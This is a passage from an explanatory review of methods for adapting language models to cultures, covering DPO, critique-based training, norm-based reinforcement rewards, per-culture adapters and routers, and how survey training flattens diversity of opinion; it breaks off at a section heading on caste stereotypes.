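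### Learning from better and worse answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The commonest method in these studies is direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the following loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

The better answer is y⁺ and the worse one is y⁻. The model being trained assigns them probabilities p, and a frozen copy from before preference training assigns them p₀. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, compared with the frozen copy. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy.

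At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2, or 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.626.

When experts correct a draft, the draft and the correction form a preference pair, with the correction as the better answer. But the model learns from every difference between the two, including the extra length of edits like Aya's.

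In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) used DPO with LoRA to separate the effect of the data's cultural source from the effect of its language. One dataset contained short sentences that Japanese crowd workers had labelled as morally wrong or not. The other contained similar judgements by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Jinnai took 14,000 training entries from each, machine-translated each set into the other language, and trained three Japanese models on the four resulting versions. Each training pair ranked the correct label above the wrong one. The table shows accuracy on Japanese judgements that the models had not seen.

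| Training data | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese judgements in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese judgements translated into English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English speakers' judgements translated into Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English speakers' judgements in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

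For all three models, Japanese judgements in English helped more than foreign judgements in Japanese, by margins ranging from 18.6 points for CALM2 to a negligible 0.8 for Swallow. The comparison favours the Japanese data somewhat, because the test came from the same collection. The two datasets also came from different crowdsourcing sites, and translation errors could have affected either.

In a second experiment, Jinnai translated ordinary English chatbot prompts into Japanese and had CALM2 write two answers to each. An automatic grader, trained on messages of which only about 0.4% were Japanese, chose between them. Training on these choices raised CALM2's accuracy on the Japanese test to 72.1%, above the 67.7% it reached with Japanese moral judgements in English. For this model, at least, practice in answering Japanese prompts helped more than cultural content in English. Training on the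 original Japanese judgements still worked best, which is a good reason to have local people write in their own language when a project can afford it.

What the model learns depends on what the labels record. The Japanese dataset labels the sentence "I'm addicted to gambling" as wrong. When Jinnai asked for a moral judgement of that sentence, GPT-3.5 found no moral error, while the version of CALM2 trained on Japanese judgements replied that gambling is morally wrong. That answer matches the label, but it would be a poor reply to someone seeking help.

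### Training on critiques

*CulFiT* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) automated the kind of critique an expert gives a draft, pointing out what it left out or got wrong. A language model wrote questions and reference answers from three existing collections of cultural facts. The model in training answered the same questions, and the first model split both sets of answers into single claims and compared them. In one example, both answers said that eggs stand for fertility and new life in Chinese culture, but only the reference answer said that they also stand for blessings. The critique summarized such gaps.

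For supervised fine-tuning, the input was the question, the draft and the critique, and the target was the reference answer. There were 25,344 such examples in English and 20,140 in other languages. DPO followed, with 16,334 pairs. To choose drafts for the pairs, Feng, Gao and colleagues used an F1 score built from two quantities:

precision = matching claims in the draft ÷ all claims in the draft

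recall = reference claims that the draft covers ÷ all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If three of a draft's four claims match three of the six claims in the reference, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.60. The pairs included only drafts with an F1 below 0.70. Including better drafts lowered accuracy on a separate test, probably because the two answers in each pair were then too similar for the model to learn much from them.

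Training rank-16 adapters raised Llama 3.1's F1 on the team's own test from 64.5 to 72.9, about level with GPT-4o's 72.8. A version trained without drafts and critiques reached 68.6, and one trained only on English data reached 70.8. These comparisons suggest the critiques helped, but the test used the same kind of machine-written references and the same scoring rule as the training.

A method that rewards a model for agreeing with a generated reference can train it to sound certain about a culture when it should be cautious. For example, one test question was how kin selection, the evolutionary theory that animals favour their relatives, influences altruism in France "as supported by research findings". The original Llama's answer was that little research deals specifically with France, and it scored 0.31. The adapted model's answer was that research findings support the idea in France,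 and it scored 0.89.

External tests give better evidence. Accuracy on CulturalBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about local knowledge, rose from 66.5% to 73.1%. On BLEnD, Llama's scores improved in 15 of the 16 countries and regions, but the lowest scores stayed low. Ethiopia's, for example, rose from 8.3 to 12.3.

### Rewarding answers that fit a norm

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so no written answer is required. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) based the scores on national norms. It selected 62 questions from the World Values Survey on which prevailing opinion differs between countries, sorted them into eight themes, and turned each country's most common answer into a statement. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide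 long-term care for their parents.

GPT-4o-mini then compared each of the model's answers with the country's statements on the closest theme. An answer earned +1 if it supported at least one statement and −1 if it contradicted any. Answers that were unrelated or evasive earned 0. The training method compares answers only with others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

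If four answers receive rewards of +1, +1, 0 and −1, their advantages are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. Training makes the first two answers more probable and the other two less probable. If all four receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal.

Zhao and colleagues used a small base model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, and 500 questions for each of nine countries. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on survey answers and with soft prompts, which are strings of trained numbers placed before the user's text in place of written instructions. The table gives averages across the nine countries. Its second measure is the distance from published national scores on six value dimensions, so lower is better.

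| Training | Similarity to survey answers | Distance from national value scores | F1 on content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Soft prompt for each country | 74.6 | 183.1 | 40.6 |
| Supervised, one model per country | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| Supervised, one model for all | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement, one model per country | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Reinforcement, one model for all | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

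Reinforcement learning did better on all three measures. The first column is the weakest evidence of its advantage, because the rewards came from the same survey as the test. The gain of about six points in content moderation is stronger evidence, because that task uses different material in nine languages.

The method depends on its grader, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers labelled 101 answers by hand against the Chinese norms, and the model agreed with 81% of their labels. This check did not measure how well it judges Iraqi or Bangladeshi norms.

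The rewards also favour answers that side with the majority. One question asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained with Iraqi rewards answered that it would, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The supervised model acknowledged that the user might feel conflicted and listed things to consider. Only the first answer clearly earns +1, although the second could be more useful to the user. Such training can lead to the loss of minority opinions, which the next section discusses.

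Some models may not need to be trained on cultural norms. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and Sang, 2026) compared putting the norms in the prompt with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning that used them. Both methods worked, and models that reasoned better gained more from the norms.

### One model or several adapters

A single model for all cultures has to give different answers to the same question. For example, Li and colleagues' training data pair the statement that men make better political leaders than women with "Disagree" for English-speaking culture and "Strongly agree" for Arabic culture. The two prompts differ only in an opening instruction that names the culture. If the model doesn't learn to rely on that instruction, training on one culture's examples can undo what it learned from another's. Training a separate adapter for each culture prevents this interference, but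 each adapter learns from less data, and the system needs a way to choose between them.

In Zhao and colleagues' supervised comparison, the joint model matched survey answers better than the separate models, scoring 79.5 to their 75.9. But it had also trained on nine times as many examples, many of which would have taught it things useful for every country, such as how to answer a survey question. The experiment therefore can't show whether mixing cultures helps or whether the extra data outweighed the interference between them.

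In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping cultures separate, using a system called CultureManager. GPT-4o wrote search queries about a culture and a task, summarised the web pages they returned, and turned the summaries into about 1,000 training examples for each culture, which nobody checked by hand. The team then trained one LoRA adapter per culture on Llama 3.1. When a request arrives, a router chooses an adapter. The router is the base model, prompted to pick the listed culture that best fits the text. If it answers "Others", no adapter applies.

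The tests covered Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Spanish and Turkish, with two tasks each, such as detecting hate speech or spam. These are the average F1 scores:

| Approach | Separate models | One model for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Original survey questions | 43.5 | 39.9 |
| Reworded survey questions (CultureLLM's method) | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| CultureManager | 54.9 | – |

A detailed prompt about cultural perspectives raised the unadapted model's score from 40.3 to 48.7 without any training. Joint training did worse with the original survey questions but better with the reworded ones, so interference does not always occur.

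CultureManager's lead could come from its different data or its separate adapters, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a single model on all of its data. That model's scores fell more than those of the jointly trained survey models, and the researchers attribute this to the mixture of task formats. This is the best evidence here for separate adapters, though it comes from classifying texts, not from conversation. Some results were also unstable. On the Chinese test for gender bias, CultureManager averaged 35.6 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14.9.

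With a larger base model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, CultureManager's advantage narrowed in Arabic but not in Bengali. In Arabic it scored 67.6, against 67.2 for the detailed prompt. In Bengali it scored 50.7, against 33.0 for the unadapted model and 18.2 for the prompt. Adapters may be most useful where the base model has the least knowledge.

*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes consulting several cultures at once. Its abstract describes a committee of experts, each with its own trained soft prompt, but the paper reports no soft-prompt training. For the experiments, the team built its agents by writing ordinary prompts for one model, IBM's Granite 3.3. The system represents the user's profile and the question's topic as lists of numbers, averages them, and picks the five of 20 national personas closest to that average. Each persona responds,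 and the model combines the responses into one answer. The team tested the system on 100 simulated user profiles and compared it with a version without the committee.

The headline result is a rise in "cultural alignment" from 0.208 to 0.820. The score has a narrow definition:

score = responses from personas whose country is on the relevant list ÷ all persona responses

The planner, another part of the same system, lists the relevant countries, so the score measures whether two parts of the system agree on which countries to consult. Software calculated the score, and no one from any of the 20 countries graded the answers. The score also had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of personas that responded, and the baseline had almost no distinct cultural personas to count. The rise in the score is not evidence that the answers became more appropriate. The average response time also rose,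 from 6 to 45 seconds.

The sample answers also raise doubts about the system's practical use. Asked whether drug-addicted neighbours are a concern, it contrasted Western views of addiction as a public health matter with an emphasis on harmony and privacy in Vietnam, Thailand and China. That could interest a student of comparative culture, but a worried neighbour in Hanoi needs local advice. *CALM* (2025) does the mixing inside the model, combining several expert components in proportions that depend on the cultural signals in the text.

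Matina uses separate adapters within a single culture. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues trained five on Llama 3.1, for Persian cooking, tourism, social and cultural questions, translation, and summarisation. Language models generated much of the data from Persian books and websites. People were more involved than in the other projects, especially for the social and cultural adapter. For one portion of that adapter's data, a model wrote deliberately un-Iranian answers as the worse answer in each pair. Human reviewers then corrected the better answers, rated the pairs and kept 30,660 of 35,000. Training with DPO was unstable, so the team switched to ORPO, a related method that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model.

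A classifier sends each request to one of Matina's adapters or, if no adapter covers the subject, to the unchanged base model. After training on 268,000 labelled prompts, the classifier was right 93.8% of the time on a test set. Three human experts compared answers from Matina's adapters and the original Llama on 300 questions per cultural subject, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Matina's answers on 80.5% of social and cultural questions, 61.7% of tourism questions and 60.6% of cooking questions. In free conversation with the whole system, 20 evaluators gave the 8-billion-weight Matina an average of 6.01 out of 10, compared with 4.61 for the original Llama and 5.01 for the unadapted version with 70 billion weights.

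These are the most convincing results in this group because Persian speakers judged the answers. They show that the data, training and routing together helped, but not that five adapters are better than one. Hosseinbeigi and colleagues also trained a single-adapter version of another model, Gemma. But its published ratings in all five areas are identical to those of the multi-adapter Llama to the second decimal place, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show whether five adapters are better.

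### When the router misreads a user's culture

Zhang and colleagues found that CultureManager's router identified the right culture more than 95% of the time on most tasks, though it was less accurate on spam. For many of the texts, the language alone indicated which of the five cultures was right. Routing would be much harder for the student whose parents chose the degree. Suppose the family is Bangladeshi and the student writes in English without mentioning that. If the router chooses "Others", the base model replies, probably with its usual advice to put the individual first. If the router instead classifies the message as Arabic because it mentions family humiliation, the student gets an answer shaped by norms from countries they may never have visited, and the student can't see the mistake in either case.

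Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much a wrong choice hurts performance. The closest evidence comes from Adilazuarda and colleagues, who tested adapters for ten cultures on one another's material. For each culture, they divided its own adapter's score by the best adapter's score, then averaged the results. An average of 1 would mean each culture's own adapter always did best. Llama adapters trained on survey answers averaged only 0.76, so another culture's adapter often did better than the culture's own.

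A routing mistake may do little harm with adapters like these, but only because they contain little that is specific to a culture. Adding NormAd's stories about etiquette to the training data raised the value to 0.89. An adapter that learns more about one culture can do more harm when the router gives it to someone from another.

A wrong adapter can also affect answers unrelated to culture. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the Llama version without instruction training scored 48.7 with the Bengali adapter and 19.7 with the Turkish one. A Bengali speaker whose request went to the Turkish adapter might therefore get worse help with chemistry, as well as etiquette advice for the wrong culture.

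The router is also likely to make more errors for people who live abroad, belong to a minority or mix languages, because they give it the most misleading clues. A safer design would fall back on the base model when the router has low confidence, as the "Others" option allows, and let users see and change the culture it has selected. When the answer depends heavily on family or community, the model could ask the user.

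### Choosing a method for a small expert dataset

Most of these experiments used survey answers or thousands of generated examples, so their results apply only indirectly to a team with a few hundred records from experts. Such a team should first try a good prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detailed prompt scored 48.7 and separate models trained on reworded survey questions scored 47.9. Fine-tuning isn't worth the added risk unless it beats the best available prompt on questions that the experts have set aside.

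Supervised fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter and few passes over the data is the natural choice when the training data are complete written answers. Eighty answers were enough for PALMS, although it adjusted all the model's weights. If the experts corrected drafts, the original drafts are worth keeping, because each draft and its correction form a preference pair without further annotation. The reviewers' comments are also worth keeping, because CulFiT's results suggest that critiques help, and comments from people who know the culture should be more reliable than generated ones.

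Reinforcement learning needs the fewest written answers, but experts would have to write the norms for the grader, check a sample of its scores for every culture, and decide when a balanced answer should score higher than a partisan one. For advice about family or health, a small team may find it easier to write the answers.

Training on a small cultural dataset alone is also risky. NormAd has only about 35 stories per country, which makes it a fair stand-in for a modest expert collection. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained Gemma adapters on NormAd alone, the average score on MMLU was 8.1. When they added survey questions, it was 55.2. They attribute such drops mainly to a weaker ability to follow instructions, so the model may have kept the knowledge itself. For Llama, adding NormAd to survey data raised the average score on offensive-language tests by 11 points. It is therefore better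 to mix expert examples with ordinary questions in several formats.

Whether to train one model for all cultures or a separate adapter for each remains an open question. When there is little data per culture, joint training lets the model learn what the cultures have in common, provided that every example is labeled with its culture. Separate adapters make more sense when the experts' answers conflict directly and the service already knows its users' culture, as a clinic or a school often does, so it doesn't need a router to guess.

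## How adaptation can erase differences of opinion

Suppose that 60% of a group gives answer A to a survey question, 30% gives B and 10% gives C. A model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen member of the group 60% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in their true proportions agrees less often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

The second model describes the group perfectly but scores 14 points lower. Any cultural alignment score that counts agreement with individual people therefore favours flattening, the loss of real differences of opinion within or between groups.

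Partial credit for near misses can favour an even less typical answer. Suppose 40% of people agree with a statement, 20% are neutral and 40% disagree, and that an exact match earns one point and a neighbouring answer earns half a point. A model then scores highest by always answering "neutral", the least common answer, which earns 0.6 points on average, compared with 0.5 for always answering "agree" or always answering "disagree".

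The design of some methods erases differences of opinion. CultureLLM uses a single average answer for each question, which leaves out every other view. CultureRL penalises an answer that contradicts a country's most common opinion, even if a third of the population would give that answer.

### Six models before and after survey training

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), a different team from CultureManager's, measured how much variety of opinion models lose when trained on survey answers. They fine-tuned six openly available models with 4 to 9 billion weights on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, Uruguay and New Zealand. The training set contained answers from 20 people per country to 31 questions, each worded in three ways. The models then answered the same questions in the role of 80 respondents per country, each described in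 the prompt by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

Both of the study's main scores depend on how similar two answers are. For questions with ordered options,

similarity = 1 − (steps between the two answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

For other questions, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the real person's answer. Diversity is the average of 1 − similarity between the model's answers for two personas from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

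Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but diversity fell sharply. The table also shows how often the fine-tuned models gave the most common human answer, and how many different options they chose per question across all personas.

| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Most common human answer, after | Options used per question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 47.6% | 1.07 |
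| Llama 3 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 57.7% | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24.5 | 3.9 | 56.5% | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.2 | 5.1 | 55.6% | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 52.3% | 1.42 |
| Mistral | 26.9 | 5.7 | 54.8% | 1.19 |
| Real respondents | – | 37.9 | 50.0% | 3.61 |

The American and Australian answers don't explain the collapse in diversity, because a second version of each model, trained without them, still scored between 0.5 and 10.6.

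The diversity score compares people from different countries, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement within a country. A model that gave every Nigerian one answer and every American another could still score well. But the fine-tuned models used fewer than two options per question for all 14 countries together, so they lost most of the differences both between and within countries.

The results only partly support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models improved by anchoring on the majority. They write that the fine-tuned models gave the most common answer more often than people do, but Gemma 2 stayed below the human rate of 49.98% in both versions, as did Qwen 3 when trained without the American and Australian data. A model that always gave the most common answer would score 100% on this measure, not 48% or 58%. Models that give nearly everyone the same answer, but match the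 majority only about half the time, must often repeat a less common answer. On attendance at religious services, for example, one version of Qwen 3 mostly chose an option that 6% of respondents had chosen.

Another example is a question about trust in people of another nationality. About 54% of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", 27% "Do not trust very much" and 15% "Do not trust at all". Nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "Do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this cautious answer is a good strategy because it is close to most human opinions. But that explanation is incomplete, because by their own similarity formula the answer scores 0.74 on average, while "Trust somewhat" would have scored 0.79. The most common answer may have been different in the small training sample, but the study doesn't report the training answers to each question.

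The study's warning about minorities also needs qualifying. It says that alignment with a Nigerian group, the one the models had matched worst, fell across all model families. In the published scores, ordinary survey training lowered alignment with this group in three of the six models and raised it in the other three. The largest fall was in Qwen 2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. Removing American and Australian answers from the training data did not protect the group, since alignment then fell in all six models.

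### How much of the loss comes from cultural training

The testing method may exaggerate the collapse. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always selects the model's most probable answer, so even a model that had learned the 60/30/10 split perfectly would answer A every time. This could well have happened, because the usual training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true proportions, as Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*.

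Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this possibility and also traced how flattening develops over successive stages of training. The study used World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and tested models on six questions that the survey training had left out. Its main measure looks at variety within a country:

retained spread = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of people's answers

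A value of 1 matches the human spread, and 0 means that every persona gets the same answer. Most of the flattening occurred before any cultural training. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 not yet trained to follow instructions scored 1.22, so its answers varied more than people's did. After supervised instruction training, which produced Tulu 3, the value was 0.59. Accuracy, the share of answers that exactly matched the respondent's, rose by 0.9 points.

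In a later version of Tulu 3, preference training on survey answers then lowered the spread of answers from 0.64 to 0.50 and raised accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, the highest of any model in the study. But always giving each country's most common answer to each question would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no spread. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represented individual respondents better.

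Tulu 3 with survey training kept 70% to 87% of the spread in human opinion in the five Western countries, but only 16% in Ethiopia and 11% in Nigeria. This gap between Western and other countries first appeared during instruction training. It was never large in Qwen 3.5, a smaller model, so it depends partly on the model.

Ziaei tested whether greedy decoding hid the variety by sampling answers at random according to each model's probabilities. Only 3.7% of Tulu 3's answers changed, and its retained spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen 3.5, 7.1% of answers changed and the spread rose from 0.62 to 0.65. In these two models, the probabilities themselves had become concentrated on one answer for each persona. But both had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, while Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Nobody has yet repeated the test on their models, so part of the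 collapse they report could still be due to greedy decoding.

### Do separate adapters keep cultures apart?

The ten-culture experiment by Adilazuarda and colleagues tests whether giving each culture its own adapter prevents flattening of the differences between cultures. They trained some adapters on survey answers alone, and others on survey answers plus Wikipedia articles, NormAd's stories or both. They tested the adapters on CultureLLM's offensive-language tasks and MMLU.

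Training on survey answers alone did little for the offensive-language tasks, and average F1 fell slightly in Gemma, Qwen and the instruction-trained Llama. Llama's published average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 45.4 to 42.8 with instruction training and from 35.1 to 33.6 without it, although the study's text describes an improvement for the instruction-trained version. Translating the survey into each culture's language didn't prevent the loss of general knowledge.

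The next table shows how the added texts changed the results for the instruction-trained Llama. The scores after training are averages of three runs.

| Training data | C-DIST | Offensive-language F1 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Survey, Wikipedia and NormAd | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |

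C-DIST, the score from the previous section, is the F1 of each culture's own adapter divided by the best adapter's F1 on the same tests, averaged across cultures. Adilazuarda and colleagues devised it to show whether adapters stay culturally distinct, but adapters can reach the maximum score of 1.0 without being distinct. For example, if the adapters for cultures A and B are identical, both might score 50 on A's tests and 40 on B's. Each culture's own adapter then equals the best score on its tests, so C-DIST is (50/50 + 40/40) ÷ 2 = 1.0. C-DIST is also 1.0 if the adapters are highly specialised, with adapter A scoring 50 on A's tests and 20 on B's, and adapter B scoring 25 on A's tests and 40 on B's. A high value means that no culture would do much better with another culture's adapter, which could be because all the adapters are alike.

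This weakness affects the study's main result. With survey data alone, the Spanish adapter was the best of the ten on eight of the ten cultures' tests, and only the Chinese and Spanish adapters came first on their own cultures' tests. Adding NormAd raised C-DIST, but afterwards only the Spanish adapter did so. In the published scores for individual adapters, NormAd also brought the other cultures' adapters closer to the best score on each test, from an average of 0.72 to 0.80. The matching adapter's advantage grew only from about 0.04 to 0.08, so most of the rise in C-DIST reflects improvement across adapters in general.

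The survey-trained adapters seem to have learned little that was specific to a culture. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained one adapter on all ten cultures' survey answers, it averaged 34.6 on the offensive-language tasks, compared with 28.0 for the separate adapters.

### Training on the whole spread of answers

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the full set of proportions. For each question, the software compares the share of people who gave each answer, p, with the model's probability for it, q:

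L = sum over all answers of p × log(p ÷ q)

In the 60/30/10 example, a model with exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0, and a model with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 0.96. If the target were only the majority answer, the ranking would reverse, with a loss of 0.51 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, applied this method to about 3,200 questions from American opinion surveys, using the answer proportions of 22 groups defined by traits such as education, party and region. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and real proportions. On new topics, training reduced this distance by 32% to 46% relative to the best alternative. For one small Llama model, it fell from 0.173 to 0.106. For comparison, treating every option as equally likely gives 0.178,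 and a fresh sample of the same respondents would give about 0.031.

Training improved predictions for all 22 groups. For that Llama model, it closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between prompting and the resampled human answers. Predictions also improved for groups missing from the training data, such as people over 65. They were closer to a group's answers when the prompt named that group than when it named a dissimilar one, so the model had learned some real differences between groups.

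Suh and colleagues also tested a system that combines several models, each trained on texts from a different community. It misidentified the most common answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for a prompted model. But the distance between its predicted proportions and the real ones was 0.285, worse than treating every option as equally likely. A model can therefore get better at identifying the majority view and still poorly predict how opinions are distributed within the group.

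The results across countries are less encouraging. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on the share of people in each country who chose each answer in the World Values Survey. Training raised the similarity between one Llama 3 model's answers and the survey's from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. They then replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one, and the trained model still scored 0.79 against the original country's answers. More than four-fifths of its gain therefore came from learning how people in general answer such questions, and only the rest depended on the country.

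Cao and colleagues also found that the trained models' predictions differed less between countries than the real answers did. Training on proportions can therefore restore disagreement within a country but still make countries seem too similar. The models did worse on new questions than on new countries, which matters for a chatbot because users rarely ask survey questions.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that flattening occurs because training tends towards simple, low-rank solutions, which use only a few independent patterns, so a model keeps the dominant opinions and drops finer distinctions. To look for evidence, they recorded which of each model's internal units were most active on the survey questions. After fine-tuning, usually less than 10% of these units were still among the most active, and in most models the new set of most active units was less than half as large as the original.

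Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this proves a cause. They didn't compare the result with fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to culture, so learning to reply with a single number might produce the same pattern. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both used LoRA, which limits the rank of the change to the weights, and their models still moved closer to the human proportions. A low-rank update therefore doesn't force a model to flatten opinion, and the choice of training target probably matters more.

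Training on the right proportions can still damage a model's other abilities. Jo trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on American opinion questions. On questions it had not seen, its average distance from the real answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, but its general knowledge got worse in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. A second version was trained on *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers of 100 people. Its general knowledge improved, but it often told only the first line of a joke and cut about a third of its stories short. These problems are another reason to mix ordinary conversations into the training data.

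### Adding variety when the model is used

Adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how the software picks an answer, takes less computation than retraining. At 0 the software always picks the most probable answer, at 1 it samples answers according to the model's probabilities, and above 1 it makes their probabilities more equal.

Temperature can only bring out differences that the model has kept. If training has left answers A, B and C with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature until A falls to 60% would give B and C 20% each, when the true figures are 30% and 10%. Changing the temperature can't correct the order of the answers either. In Jo's experiment, the best single temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, less than training did. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires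 knowing the survey results in advance.

Another approach is to ask the model for a percentage for each answer, then draw an answer at random according to those percentages. Ziaei tried this with GPT-4o on whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. In the ordinary test, the model had answered "never justifiable" for every persona. With the new method, the spread of answers almost exactly matched the human spread. But on the importance of family, where nearly everyone agrees, the method produced twice the human spread. Accuracy across all six questions fell by 12 points. Some loss is unavoidable, because drawing answers lowers agreement even when the proportions are correct, as in the 60/30/10 example.

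Ziaei also sent 5% of the questions to a different model without survey training. This raised the overall retained spread from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36. But the second model matched respondents only 39% of the time, so some of the added spread was probably error. Spread alone is a poor target because random answers are also widely spread.

Rewarding common answers in reinforcement learning reduced the spread of opinion further. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 with a reward equal to an answer's frequency divided by that of the most common answer. In the 60/30/10 case, A would earn 1, B 0.5 and C 0.17. Always answering A would therefore earn an average of 1, while answering in the true proportions would earn 0.77. As expected, retained spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward used the real human proportions but scored each answer separately. To preserve variety, a reward has to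 compare a whole batch of answers with those of the whole population.

### Richer descriptions of people and customs

A model may give similar answers to different people because the prompt says too little about them. Ziaei's personas were about 60 words long and included religion, trust in others and broad values, but two people who fit the same description can still disagree. The study estimated that if a model gave the average answer of all the people who shared a persona, its answers would have about 31% of the spread found in human answers.

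Tulu 3 with survey training fell below this estimate for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. In those countries, its output must have left out some differences that the personas did describe. Longer personas might not help much until training corrects this problem.

Interviews provide far more detail. Ziaei cites earlier work in which models given transcripts of two-hour interviews reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Few projects can interview everyone they want to represent, but a chatbot that gives advice is already talking to the person concerned. Asking a few questions about the user's own family may help more than using a detailed national profile.

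The evidence for richer training texts is mixed. NormAd's stories helped Llama with the offensive-language tasks, but Gemma and Qwen did no better on those tasks after training on survey answers and NormAd than with no training. Adding Wikipedia gave two of the three models their best general knowledge scores, but lowered C-DIST in all three below its level with survey answers and NormAd alone. These sources also describe each custom mostly from one point of view. Stories in which members of the same culture disagree would be a better remedy for flattening, but Adilazuarda and colleagues didn't test any.

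### When variety helps a counsellor or tutor

A model should reproduce the population's proportions when it stands in for survey respondents, but not when it gives advice. If a counselling chatbot drew its advice from the 60/30/10 split, one client in ten would get the least common view by chance, whatever their circumstances. To reflect the range of views within each conversation, the chatbot should ask about the client's situation and fairly describe the choices open to them.

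This matters for the student whose parents chose the degree. Even within one town, some parents would cut off contact, others would be angry for a month, and others would be relieved to hear the truth. A chatbot trained on one average answer may tell the student that the family will never accept the decision. A better one would ask how the parents reacted to earlier disappointments. It could then discuss changing course, finishing the degree or asking a trusted relative to speak to them first.

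Some questions need one sound answer. Someone who describes an overdose needs emergency help, and the reply should not present differing opinions about medicine. The survey question about whether wife-beating is justifiable also needs one answer. With survey training, Tulu 3 answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 personas, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). This is a wrong prediction of Kenyan opinion, but a woman who asks whether her husband may hit her should get the same clear answer everywhere. Knowing that opinions differ still helps with the rest of the reply, because some relatives may side with the husband and may not be safe to confide in.

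The same distinction applies to a model used as a tutor. A sum has one correct answer, and a tutor that changed it to match pupils' beliefs would be useless. But if the tutor always presents the majority view for an essay on whether grandparents should live with their children, it teaches pupils who disagree that they are outsiders in their own culture.

Developers can build this distinction into the data by asking several experts, independently, whether each prompt has one sound answer or several reasonable ones. If the experts agree on a single answer, training should make the model give it consistently. If they give different answers for good reasons, developers should keep those answers in the dataset and test whether the trained model can still produce them.

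## How stereotypes and local prejudices get into adapted models

Training data can preserve the full range of local opinion and still be unfair, because some common opinions are prejudices. Much of the recent evidence comes from India, where caste ranks people by birth. Brahmins traditionally stand at the top and Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable, at the bottom. A surname often reveals a person's caste, so a model trained on text that never mentions caste can still learn to treat castes differently.

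### Four ways in

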